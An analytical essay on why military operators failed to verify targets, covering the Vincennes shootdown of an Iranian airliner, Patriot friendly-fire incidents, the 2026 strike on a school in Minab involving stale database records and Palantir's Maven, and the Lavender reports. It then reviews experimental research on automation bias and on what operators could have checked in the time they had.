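The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combined a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. On the morning of the shootdown, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off desks in the room where the crew tracked aircraft. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian air force, which had just moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend.

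The investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, worked mainly from the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded the radar and computer data second by second, and which buttons most operators pressed. They did not record the console actions of the captain and his two senior advisers, so what those three looked at is known only from testimony. Times below are in UTC, three and a half hours behind Iran, and distances are in nautical miles.

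| Time | On the data tapes | Among the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Radar detects an aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away, and the computers number it 4474 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders require for every aircraft from Iran |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131. The computers merge the two tracks and drop 4474 | A look at the airline schedule produces no match |
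| 06:50 | 34 miles away, 6,160 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | The British warship HMS Manchester transmits 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman | The ship reports an F-14 to the task force commander. One officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, about 10,000 feet, climbing. One console selects the new 4474 for five seconds | Warnings continue by radio |
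| 06:53 | 16 miles away, 11,230 feet, climbing | From about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet, climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | The first missile hits at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship | |

By the investigators' count, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

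### A reply from another aircraft

The military code came from the ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which queries aircraft transponders. Air traffic controllers use Mode III, and both civilian and military aircraft reply in it. Mode II is military, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s answered in it with the code 1100. Airbus, which built the airliner, had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

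The Vincennes could send these queries in two ways. The main computers queried aircraft automatically at one-minute intervals and attached each answer to a track. The identification supervisor could also send a query himself and read the answer on a separate indicator. When he selected a track to query, the equipment accepted answers only from around that track's distance. This listening window stayed at that distance as the aircraft moved, unless he shifted it by hand.

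According to the investigators' analysis of the tapes, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the window for receiving replies stayed near the airport. The weather that day had formed a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals unusually far, so an aircraft parked on the ground could have answered a query from the ship. When "1100" appeared on the indicator, the supervisor took it for the airliner's reply and announced an F-14. The main computers recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner.

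The tapes support the claims about the window and the airliner's real code, but nobody has established which aircraft sent the reply. The investigators thought that a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground could have sent it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, called this plausible but said the source could not be verified. Hew, who takes the explanation from the psychologist Gary Klein's 1996 account, treats all of it as plausible but unconfirmed. That is right about the parked aircraft but too cautious about the window, because the 1988 investigation had already given the misplaced window as a formal opinion. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents the whole explanation as fact, including the parked aircraft.

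Once the supervisor had announced an F-14, the label spread without the evidence behind it. An operator attached the tag "F-14" to the symbol on the large screen. Several of the crew also heard "F-14" on an internal voice circuit and believed that it came from the ship's signals intelligence room, whose staff denied having said it. A single misread indicator could therefore look like two separate reports. The task force commander, on a ship in Bahrain, agreed by radio that the Vincennes could fire if the aircraft ignored warnings. The investigators noted that he had no usable live data link and could not have checked what the Vincennes told him. His approval therefore did not independently confirm the identification.

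### Track 4474

The other confusion concerns the airliner's first track number, 4474. Computers on several ships shared tracks over a data link, and when the Vincennes replaced 4474 with 4131, the old number became free for reuse. Three minutes later it belonged to a friendly strike aircraft more than a hundred miles away.

Hew's account of what happened next begins with the 1992 memoir of the captain, Will Rogers. Rogers recalled that as the airliner came within 20 miles, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?", using the airliner's old number. At least one of the crew seems to have typed those four digits into a console, which returned data on the strike aircraft. Hew's sources for the claim that this aircraft was descending and gaining speed are Dotterway's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, and a later article by Dotterway and Nancy Roberts.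 If this is right, the crew member was trying to check the airliner but received accurate data on a different aircraft.

The tapes support some of this. They show a console selecting the new 4474 at 06:52, the minute in which Hew places the captain's question, and give its speed as 448 knots. Two of the Vincennes crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, when the tapes put it at about 380. The match is suggestive, but the record attributes the look-up to a console labelled FC-1, not to the tactical information coordinator, whose reports of descent reached the captain. The investigators also found that the altitudes passed to the captain stayed correct until 06:53:45, so the false reports began at least 45 seconds after the look-up. Nobody has shown how the strike aircraft's data would have travelled from one console to the other in that time.

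The 1988 investigation found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 during the engagement, and concluded that no track crossover had taken place. This seems to contradict Hew, but the investigation's conclusions do not consider that a crew member might keep using a number after it had been reassigned to another aircraft.

There are other possible explanations for the reports of descent. The coordinator may have called out only distances, which were falling, and others may have mistaken them for altitudes, or he may have misread his display and swapped the two. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously bends new information to fit it. Some of the crew's memories are also unreliable. One crew member recalled the airliner at 7,800 feet when the missiles hit, but the tapes show it passing that height 33 seconds after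 the impact, as it fell into the sea.

Hew gives the same diagnosis for the parked aircraft's code and the reused number. People and machines can't pass a meaning to each other directly, so they convert it into symbols, which somebody has to convert back. He calls these steps "down conversion" and "up conversion", and argues that the second failed on the Vincennes. The captain probably meant the aircraft approaching the ship. He referred to it as "4474", and whoever typed the digits didn't ask which aircraft they stood for. Programmers call this fault a dangling pointer, an address that a program keeps using after the memory there has been reused for something else. With the military code, the crew linked a reply to a symbol because the two appeared together on their equipment, although they belonged to aircraft miles apart.

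Hew first hypothesised that the design of the ship's command centre led the captain and his team to process information as mere symbols. He gave this up because testing it would require knowing what was going on in their minds. His narrower claim about messages is easier to test, since the tapes recorded many of them.

This explanation covers the code and the number, but it doesn't explain the false reports of descent well unless the look-up caused them. Scenario fulfilment is close to the opposite fault, because the crew had a meaningful story that fitted the events. Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with American ships in April, F-14s had arrived at Bandar Abbas a week before, and now an aircraft was heading for a ship that was fighting Iranian boats. If the medical specialists are right, the crew misread plain numbers because they already had a fixed idea of what the numbers should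 mean.

### Whether the crew could have checked

Kahn and colleagues give the opposing diagnosis, treating the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official record doesn't support the claim that Aegis made this identification. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The label in the computers was "unknown, assumed enemy" until an operator added "F-14", so the crew had no "airliner" identification to reject.

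The computers held the correct transponder code and altitude data showing a steady climb. The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on that information alone. Whether the crew could have checked a claim about the aircraft depends on whether it concerned the aircraft's descent or its identity.

The officer who advised the captain on air defence had a display with the correct altitude, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown it increasing. Instead of checking, the officer passed on the coordinator's reports of a descent, and said afterwards, "I had no reason to doubt them." This was a failure to verify, though it is easier to understand because the display didn't show the altitude trend. Three others on watch supported the report of descent, but Crowe doubted that they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain was less able to check,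 because his attention and his large screen were on the gunboats, and the screen couldn't show altitude. He also had a small display, but routinely left it to operators who, he said, were better trained to read it.

Checking the identity was much harder. Crowe wrote that the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. Even a perfect reading of its Mode III code would have done little to identify it, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along the commercial routes. After hearing of the military code, the coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. That should have weakened the case for an F-14 somewhat, but the officer in charge of air defence accepted the military code as genuine because Iranian fighters used both modes.

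The crew made two more checks, and both went wrong. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the air-defence officer had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor did not find it. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late. The Vincennes also sent repeated warnings on the distress frequencies, and when nobody answered, the captain took the silence as a sign of hostility. The investigators thought that the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the distress channel, because they were busy with take-off and with two sets of air traffic controllers. They also thought that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Crews had little experience of warning airliners. Of the 150 challenges that American ships issued in the Gulf the month before, 125 went to Iranian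 military aircraft and two to commercial ones.

The best independent evidence was about 18 miles away, on the USS Sides. Some of its crew read the aircraft's code, watched it climb, and judged it to be a regular Iran Air service known to sailors as the Haj flight. The ship's captain also saw no threat, partly because the aircraft would not pass close to his ship and showed no radar emissions. One of his sailors said he had passed the identification to the officer directing the ship's weapons, but the officer did not remember hearing it, and it never reached the Vincennes. The Sides was by then under the Vincennes's tactical command. The Vincennes crew might have learned of the doubt by asking directly, but their displays did not show that anyone on the Sides disagreed.

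Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, in which case an officer could have prevented 290 deaths by glancing at the display in front of him. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked, and because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified "assumed hostile" aircraft much as he treated an F-14. If Crowe is right, the crew needed to know what the aircraft was, and they had no equipment that could have identified it for certain in the time they had.

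### The Patriot's classifications

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the software itself supplied the false information, whereas on the Vincennes people had supplied it and the tapes later showed that the computers had been right. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar, because its flight matched a pattern in the software. The inquiry criticised the pattern as too broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have used. The aircraft also did not reply to the battery's identification query, so the battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile heading towards them and had no friendly reply to contradict it.

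A friendly aircraft descending towards its base and a missile diving at a radar can produce similar measurements of speed, height and course. The missile symbol did not show the crew how loosely the track had fitted the missile pattern.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the Patriot as an example of automation bias. It says that the operators acted on the system's classification although they had noticed that it was unreliable and that some of the displays were incorrect. But it also argues that automation bias requires accessible evidence against the machine's cue, and that an error can fall outside the concept if the operator had an unreasonable workload or lacked time to verify. By that standard the Patriot is a doubtful example. The operators had noticed problems with the system in general, which gave them some reason to doubt every track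 but did not show them which ones were false. With unreliable identification equipment and ten seconds to veto, they could do little to test any one track.

The operators could still have held fire because of their general doubt. That would have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would have been dangerous if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, which would have been homing in on their own radar.

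## Outdated records and too little time

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had minutes or seconds to judge an aircraft they had never seen before. Planners who choose a building to strike can usually look at it again, because it stays where it is. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The US military's target database still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, so even a display that showed the entry correctly would have misled the person reading it. Nothing published so far suggests that the missiles missed their aim point or that a display confused two objects.

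Anyone can check the satellite images of the site, and researchers have named the dead. However, accounts of what happened inside the US military come almost entirely from anonymous sources. The fullest is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg reconstruction that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. CNN published another account in July, based on three people familiar with the decisions. Many other articles repeat one of these two, and some officials may have spoken to both Bloomberg and CNN, so the number of outlets reporting a detail is a poor guide to how well it has been confirmed.

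### The building and its entry in the database

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the IRGC base in one compound. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, puts the building less than 100 yards from the naval installation and cites an Amnesty International analysis that found the wall between them was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times, the walls and entrances separating the two were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of the CNN report, adds that images from December 2025 show dozens of people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

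For about nine years, any analyst responsible for the entry could have checked it against commercially available images without time pressure. The analyst probably had no reason to look. A building that becomes a school keeps its roof and its coordinates, so someone who opens a new image to see whether the facility still exists will find that it does. This may explain why the sources describe the evidence so differently. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that there was clear evidence of a change of purpose. According to Newser's summary of a report by the news site Semafor, former officials described subtle changes that analysts failed to spot. Someone checking whether the building is still standing can easily overlook painted walls and a pitch that would be obvious to someone checking whether it is a school.

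One analyst did notice, in 2019 or possibly earlier, that the site had changed, but logged remarks about it in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting. The analyst had the picture, the time and the skill to test the old classification, yet it stayed in place. The published accounts don't make clear whether the analyst could have corrected the main entry or tried to tell anyone who could. A planner who opened that entry in 2026 would have seen no sign that the remarks existed.

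The Decoder, which also draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative target database, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. It also reports that staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but no one updated the database.

The same article cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared, so the picture on file already showed evidence against the label. CNN's sources say that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including that on the IRGC site, was more than ten years old. Both claims could be true if the classification was older than the latest picture attached to it. A reviewer might then have caught the mistake by looking at the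 image already on file without assuming that it showed a naval facility.

### The warnings and the approval

As the war approached, analysts hurried to update thousands of target records but did not finish. According to CNN's sources, they started with mobile targets and sites that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile positions and aircraft. Aydogan (2026), who also reports CNN's findings, writes that this left fixed locations largely unverified. The order made sense as a way of protecting American troops, and a mobile launcher's position goes out of date much faster than a building's. However, a building's use can change while its position stays the same, and analysts who start with mobile targets will not reach that kind of error until the end of the update.

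The targeting system carried warnings that some records were old and needed review. A senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could go on the list, according to Antena 3. Straight Arrow News, relaying the same CNN report, says senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway, and two of the report's sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Those two also said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. A White House official replied that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

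If this account is right, the commanders were better placed to prevent the strike than anyone else that week. They did not have the 2019 remarks, but they knew the information was old and could have ordered a new image, postponed the strike or dropped the target. The rule sensibly required a person with authority to make a decision about old data, but as far as the reports show, it did not require that person to get new evidence first.

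In the commanders' defence, a warning that a record is old is a weak signal if most of the target list carries it. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets have the warning and that five of those 600 are no longer military sites. A commander who considers each one separately will rightly conclude that it is very probably still military, but if he approves all 600 for that reason, he will approve strikes on five civilian sites. Spending half an hour checking each flagged record would take 300 hours and might find most of the five. It is not public whether commanders at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, saw the warnings one by one or approved the flagged targets in bulk.

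The New Indian Express, explaining the Bloomberg findings, reports that confidence in the site's military classification remained high through the later reviews. This is hard to reconcile with warnings that the intelligence was old, unless reviewers stopped seeing those warnings after a senior officer approved the target. The approval may then have reassured them. This is a guess, but it would repeat what happened on the Vincennes, where the crew kept using the label "F-14" after losing track of the doubts about it.

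Many people handled the target. The usual process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who match targets with weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If six reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a mistake, at least one would notice it about 88% of the time. But most of these reviewers had no independent evidence. A lawyer who reads that a building is an IRGC naval facility may correctly conclude that this type of facility is a lawful target. A missile crew works from coordinates and cannot see the building. Normally, only the imagery specialists could compare the entry with the place itself.

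Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm might also have made that comparison. The Biden administration built up such teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Human Rights Watch (2026) writes that US targeting had come to include several intelligence sources, advice on the civilian surroundings and confirmation that the target was lawful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the teams, and Centcom's went from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, says that officials later refilled a few positions for the Iran campaign. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that planners had decided not to involve the team.

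Nobody can be sure the team would have caught the error, but it had a better chance than most others in the chain because its job included mapping the civilian surroundings and judging whether civilians were present. People doing that work have a reason to search for schools, whatever the target database contains.

### What Maven contributed

Centcom wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the IRGC's naval division was high on its list of targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Palantir's Maven Smart System under its outdated classification as an IRGC naval facility, and the system recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. The software may have made no error of its own in giving the site a high priority, because any sensible ranking by Centcom's aims would put such a facility near the top.

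Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that no evidence showed that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

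Suppose an officer believes that Maven flags outdated records. She sees a target without a flag and concludes that the record is current. If the software never looks for outdated records, it will show no flag whether the record is current or ten years old, and the missing flag gives her no information. She can't discover this from the screen. Somebody has to tell her what the software tests for, which at Minab would have meant passing on the terms of a contract to the people who used the product. (Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter.)

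This account seems to conflict with CNN's, in which warnings about old records did exist. The warnings may have appeared in the platform where staff developed targets but not in Maven, in which case people working in Maven would have seen the entry without them. The reports do not establish whether this happened, or whether the data that Maven combines included a recent image of the site. If it did, the system had evidence against the label, but nothing in it connected the image to the label.

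Several officials have said that AI was not the cause. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought ordinary human error was a likely source of the mistake and new technology an unlikely one. It also reported that the language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list, and Semafor's sources blamed people along the whole targeting chain. Nobody has produced evidence that a model mistook the school for a base, or that software selected it without human involvement.

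These statements mostly concern where the mistake began, and they are probably right about that. But the inquiry officials attribute the failure to catch it partly to Maven, because staff trusted the system and it let them work quickly. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies current military tasks can speed up that type of error.

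### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

The school was in session when the missiles struck at about 11:20 a.m., less than a minute apart. Staff had just learned that the war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials at first reported 168 dead. On 9 April, the Minab prosecutor lowered this to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Amnesty International also reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported the highest toll, 182 people, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. They may have mistaken the early total of 168 for a count of children. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys, although many articles call the building a girls' school.

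Some in the Pentagon realised within hours that the strike was American, according to the Los Angeles Times. In March, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, reported on the preliminary findings. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages, the last of which is a full review of the satellite imagery and other intelligence. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that nobody had ordered the full review, and that sources considered the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official answered that the Pentagon's special investigation was meant to replace that review.

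The general who led that investigation came from outside Centcom and submitted findings in April. Centcom held on to them because, the same official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. It was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

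The delay has affected other strikes too. Cohen's sources said that Centcom had let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. A database without links to other analysts' notes will produce more than one outdated entry, and only a review of many strikes can show how many. Lewis considers such reviews more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because without them a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

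### How long a review takes

A proper review of one target means reading the record, noting the dates, opening a recent image and searching another database. If that takes 30 minutes, reviewing a thousand targets takes 500 hours. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in about five and a half hours.

The 500 hours amount to 63 analysts working for one eight-hour day, or nine analysts working for a week. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The New Indian Express reports that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the war, and that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. A force with tens of thousands of intelligence personnel could probably have supplied the hours, though perhaps not from people with the right training and access.

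Software increases the number of targets much faster than an organisation can add reviewers. If the twenty people in Kahn and colleagues' army unit had to review the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can process, they would have just under two minutes for each target in an eight-hour shift. A cell of two thousand would have more than three hours for each. The staffing and capacity figures come from different settings, and nobody has reported twenty people working at that rate, but any organisation that used Maven's full capacity with the smaller staff would have the same two minutes per target.

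The time saved by faster software could be used for review. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and judge how well each fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, according to people involved in the inquiry. If ten people each saved four hours, they could have spent those 40 hours on 80 half-hour checks of the oldest records. Instead, the time seems to have been used to produce more targets sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies the subject at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many strikes on potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have extremely little time to review them.

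### The twenty seconds in the Lavender account

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, for the magazines +972 and Local Call, on an Israeli system of that name. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war in Gaza, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that it was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

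The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. Later reporting has also disputed the account.

The testimony and the denial are partly compatible. The military described what analysts must do, and the officers described what they and their colleagues did in particular weeks. An army can require independent examination and still have units that ignore the rule under pressure. But six anonymous officers can't establish how common the practice was, and the 20-second figure is best read as their estimate for some approvals, not a measured average for the war.

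If the officers' description is accurate, the check was both too short and too narrow. Confirming that a target is a man catches only the cases in which the system has marked a woman, so a male teacher or policeman marked by mistake would always pass. Longer reviews would help only if analysts also examined other evidence, such as the messages or contacts that led the system to mark him. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 people on the list would have taken 18,500 hours, or a little over three weeks for 100 analysts working eight hours a day.

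### Whether the operator could have waited

The flight time of an incoming missile limits how long operators have to verify it. The crew of a Patriot battery can't spend an hour checking whether a track is a real missile, because the missile would land long before they finished. Warning of a nuclear attack also leaves little time, since an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. An organisation can prepare for an attack, but it can't extend the time available to check a warning.

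The building at Minab had stood for more than a decade and would still have been there after a delay of an hour or a day. The United States and Israel had also chosen when the war would start. The deadline came from a plan to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, and people could have changed that plan.

Planners had a serious reason for the haste. A large first strike can destroy an enemy's missiles before they are fired, while a slower campaign gives the enemy time to scatter its forces and could lead to deaths among the attacker's forces. This argument is strong for launchers and aircraft, whose records the analysts also updated first. It is weaker for administrative and storage buildings, but still has some force because the people and equipment inside can leave. The planners could have struck the targets with fresh records on the first day and left the fixed sites with old records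 for later in the week. They would have lost some surprise against those sites, and probably little against the rest.

Some cases fall in between. A truck carrying rockets may be visible for ten minutes before it drives into a tunnel, so the enemy sets the deadline, but waiting may at worst mean a lost opportunity. Much depends on whether the opportunity will come again. Abraham's sources said that the Israeli military often tracked the men Lavender had marked and struck them when they returned home. A force that can wait for a man to come home can usually spend more than 20 seconds checking whether he is a militant.

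A shortage of time may feel the same to an analyst whether her superiors or an incoming missile caused it, but her superiors could have given her more time. If they hand her 1,000 targets in the morning and want them back by the afternoon, she can't check them properly, however conscientious she is. Cutting staff has the same effect as tightening the deadline, because the remaining people have fewer minutes for each target. At Centcom, both happened together.

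Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools let American leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. By the end of the war's first month, US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets. In July, Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. Planners in February could not have known how long the war would last, but their list would be nearly empty within five months, and they could have moved a flagged building down it by a few days.

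## Failing to check and being unable to check

Two officers could each approve a strike on the same building and both be wrong about what it is. One might have had live video of the building and not opened it, while the other had only a label from a database. Their decision logs would look the same, and people might say that both trusted the machine too much. That criticism would be fair to the officer with the video, but the other had nothing to check the label against.

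Psychologists have studied cases like that of the officer with the video for more than thirty years. Their experiments are the best available evidence on what a person adds to a machine's judgment. Each experiment's relevance to command systems depends on whether its participants could have found out that the machine was wrong.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied pilots in the 1990s and traced automation bias to a shortcut, in which people rely on the machine's signal instead of looking for themselves. They divided the bias into two errors. An operator makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong cue although other information contradicts it. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no alert, although other information shows that she should. For example, a pilot might let the aircraft drift off its planned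 altitude because no alarm has sounded, although the altimeter in front of him shows the drift.

Errors of omission are easy to overlook in an investigation because there is no bad advice to find. Any Centcom staff who took the lack of a flag in Maven to mean that the Minab record was current made this kind of error, provided they had access to a newer picture of the site and time to check it.

Mosier and colleagues' 1992 experiment is the classic study of errors of commission, and Jovchevski and colleagues use it to introduce the subject. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine, so the automated checklist tripled the error rate. The cockpit technology is now more than thirty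 years old, but the result is still the clearest case of trained professionals following a machine when the evidence in front of them showed it was wrong.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from relying too much on automation. A 2023 experiment with mammograms found that wrong advice from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and that the less experienced were more likely to follow it. But Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Accurate software doesn't solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more of these errors among people whose aid was constantly accurate than among people whose aid varied in accuracy. This makes sense if people check less after their checks find no errors. If software is wrong once in a thousand cases, an operator will usually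 have to check hundreds of labels to find an error, and she may stop checking before then.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the operator never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine, and in the strong form, she consults it but follows the machine anyway. An officer who sees the label "hostile" and doesn't check the aircraft's altitude shows the weak form. If she sees that the aircraft is climbing, concludes that it is probably an airliner, and fires because the system still labels it "hostile", she shows the strong form.

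The two forms probably have different causes. The weak form occurs when people skip a check to save effort. Deferring after a check requires a further cause, such as a belief that the machine knows better. In early work, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that this belief strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting facts were easy to see. In a later study they found a fairly weak link, and concluded that attention matters more than belief when evidence takes effort to find.

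An experiment on electronic prescribing illustrates the failure to check. David Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system that sometimes offered incorrect advice. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice. The students could have checked the advice by opening other information on the screen, and one reason for the errors of commission was that they opened less of it.

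Jovchevski and colleagues rely for the strong form on a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from the AI. This made them more accurate in 29 cases and overturned a correct assessment in 38, or about 7% of all cases. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

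A sceptic can reply that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate, and who has seen the AI do well, is being reasonable when she defers. On this view, strong automation bias requires someone to be confident that the machine is wrong and obey it anyway, which seems unlikely to happen often. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, and then accepts an AI's "high risk" label even though he knows that the AI's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's. He has a specific reason to distrust the label, so his lack of confidence doesn't excuse him.

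The loan officer example works because he knows about the flaw. The pathology figures are weaker evidence. When the experts deferred to the AI, their answer improved 43% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by keeping their own view. This suggests that they trusted the AI slightly too much overall, but it doesn't show that any one of the 38 bad reversals was unreasonable when the expert made it, because even well-judged deference sometimes leads to errors.

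A trust game provides better evidence. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had players study a stranger's earlier choices and then decide whether to cooperate with that stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated anyway when they got no advice, compared with 44% when an adviser labelled as an AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The AI label was enough to make many players act against a firm judgment they had based on evidence.

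### Evidence within reach

Both forms of automation bias require accessible evidence against the machine, and the Patriot is a doubtful example because it may not have met this condition. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with her best effort, recognise that it contradicts the machine. Evidence in the system doesn't count if it would take the operator unreasonable effort to reach. From the reports about Lavender, they argue that if analysts had no time to verify, the resulting deaths were not due to automation bias. They call such cases wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

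Training, reminders and better habits may help operators who fail to check information, but they can't help an officer whose console gives her nothing to check it against. An inquiry that blames automation bias for her mistake will probably recommend training for her and leave the console unchanged.

The definition is harder to apply to a long queue of targets. Suppose an analyst has to decide on 240 targets in an eight-hour shift, at two minutes each, when a proper check takes half an hour. She could check any one of them, so the evidence about each target seems accessible, but she could check only 16 in the whole shift. If she checks 16 and approves the other 224 on the system's recommendation, those 224 approvals surely don't show bias, since she had no time to check them. If she checks none, she has failed to do something she could have done, but only for 16 targets, and nobody can say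 which. Experiments seldom raise this problem because participants usually have time to consider every case.

People also follow machines for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought that software for predicting reoffending was not particularly reliable. They preferred to use it anyway because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An officer who must write a justification when she refuses a target, but not when she approves one, has a similar incentive to approve. Her approvals would look like automation bias in the records, even if she doubted the system.

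Failing to verify also covers more than automation bias, because the unchecked claim may come from a person, as it did when crew members on the Vincennes reported that an approaching aircraft was descending.

### When people could see for themselves

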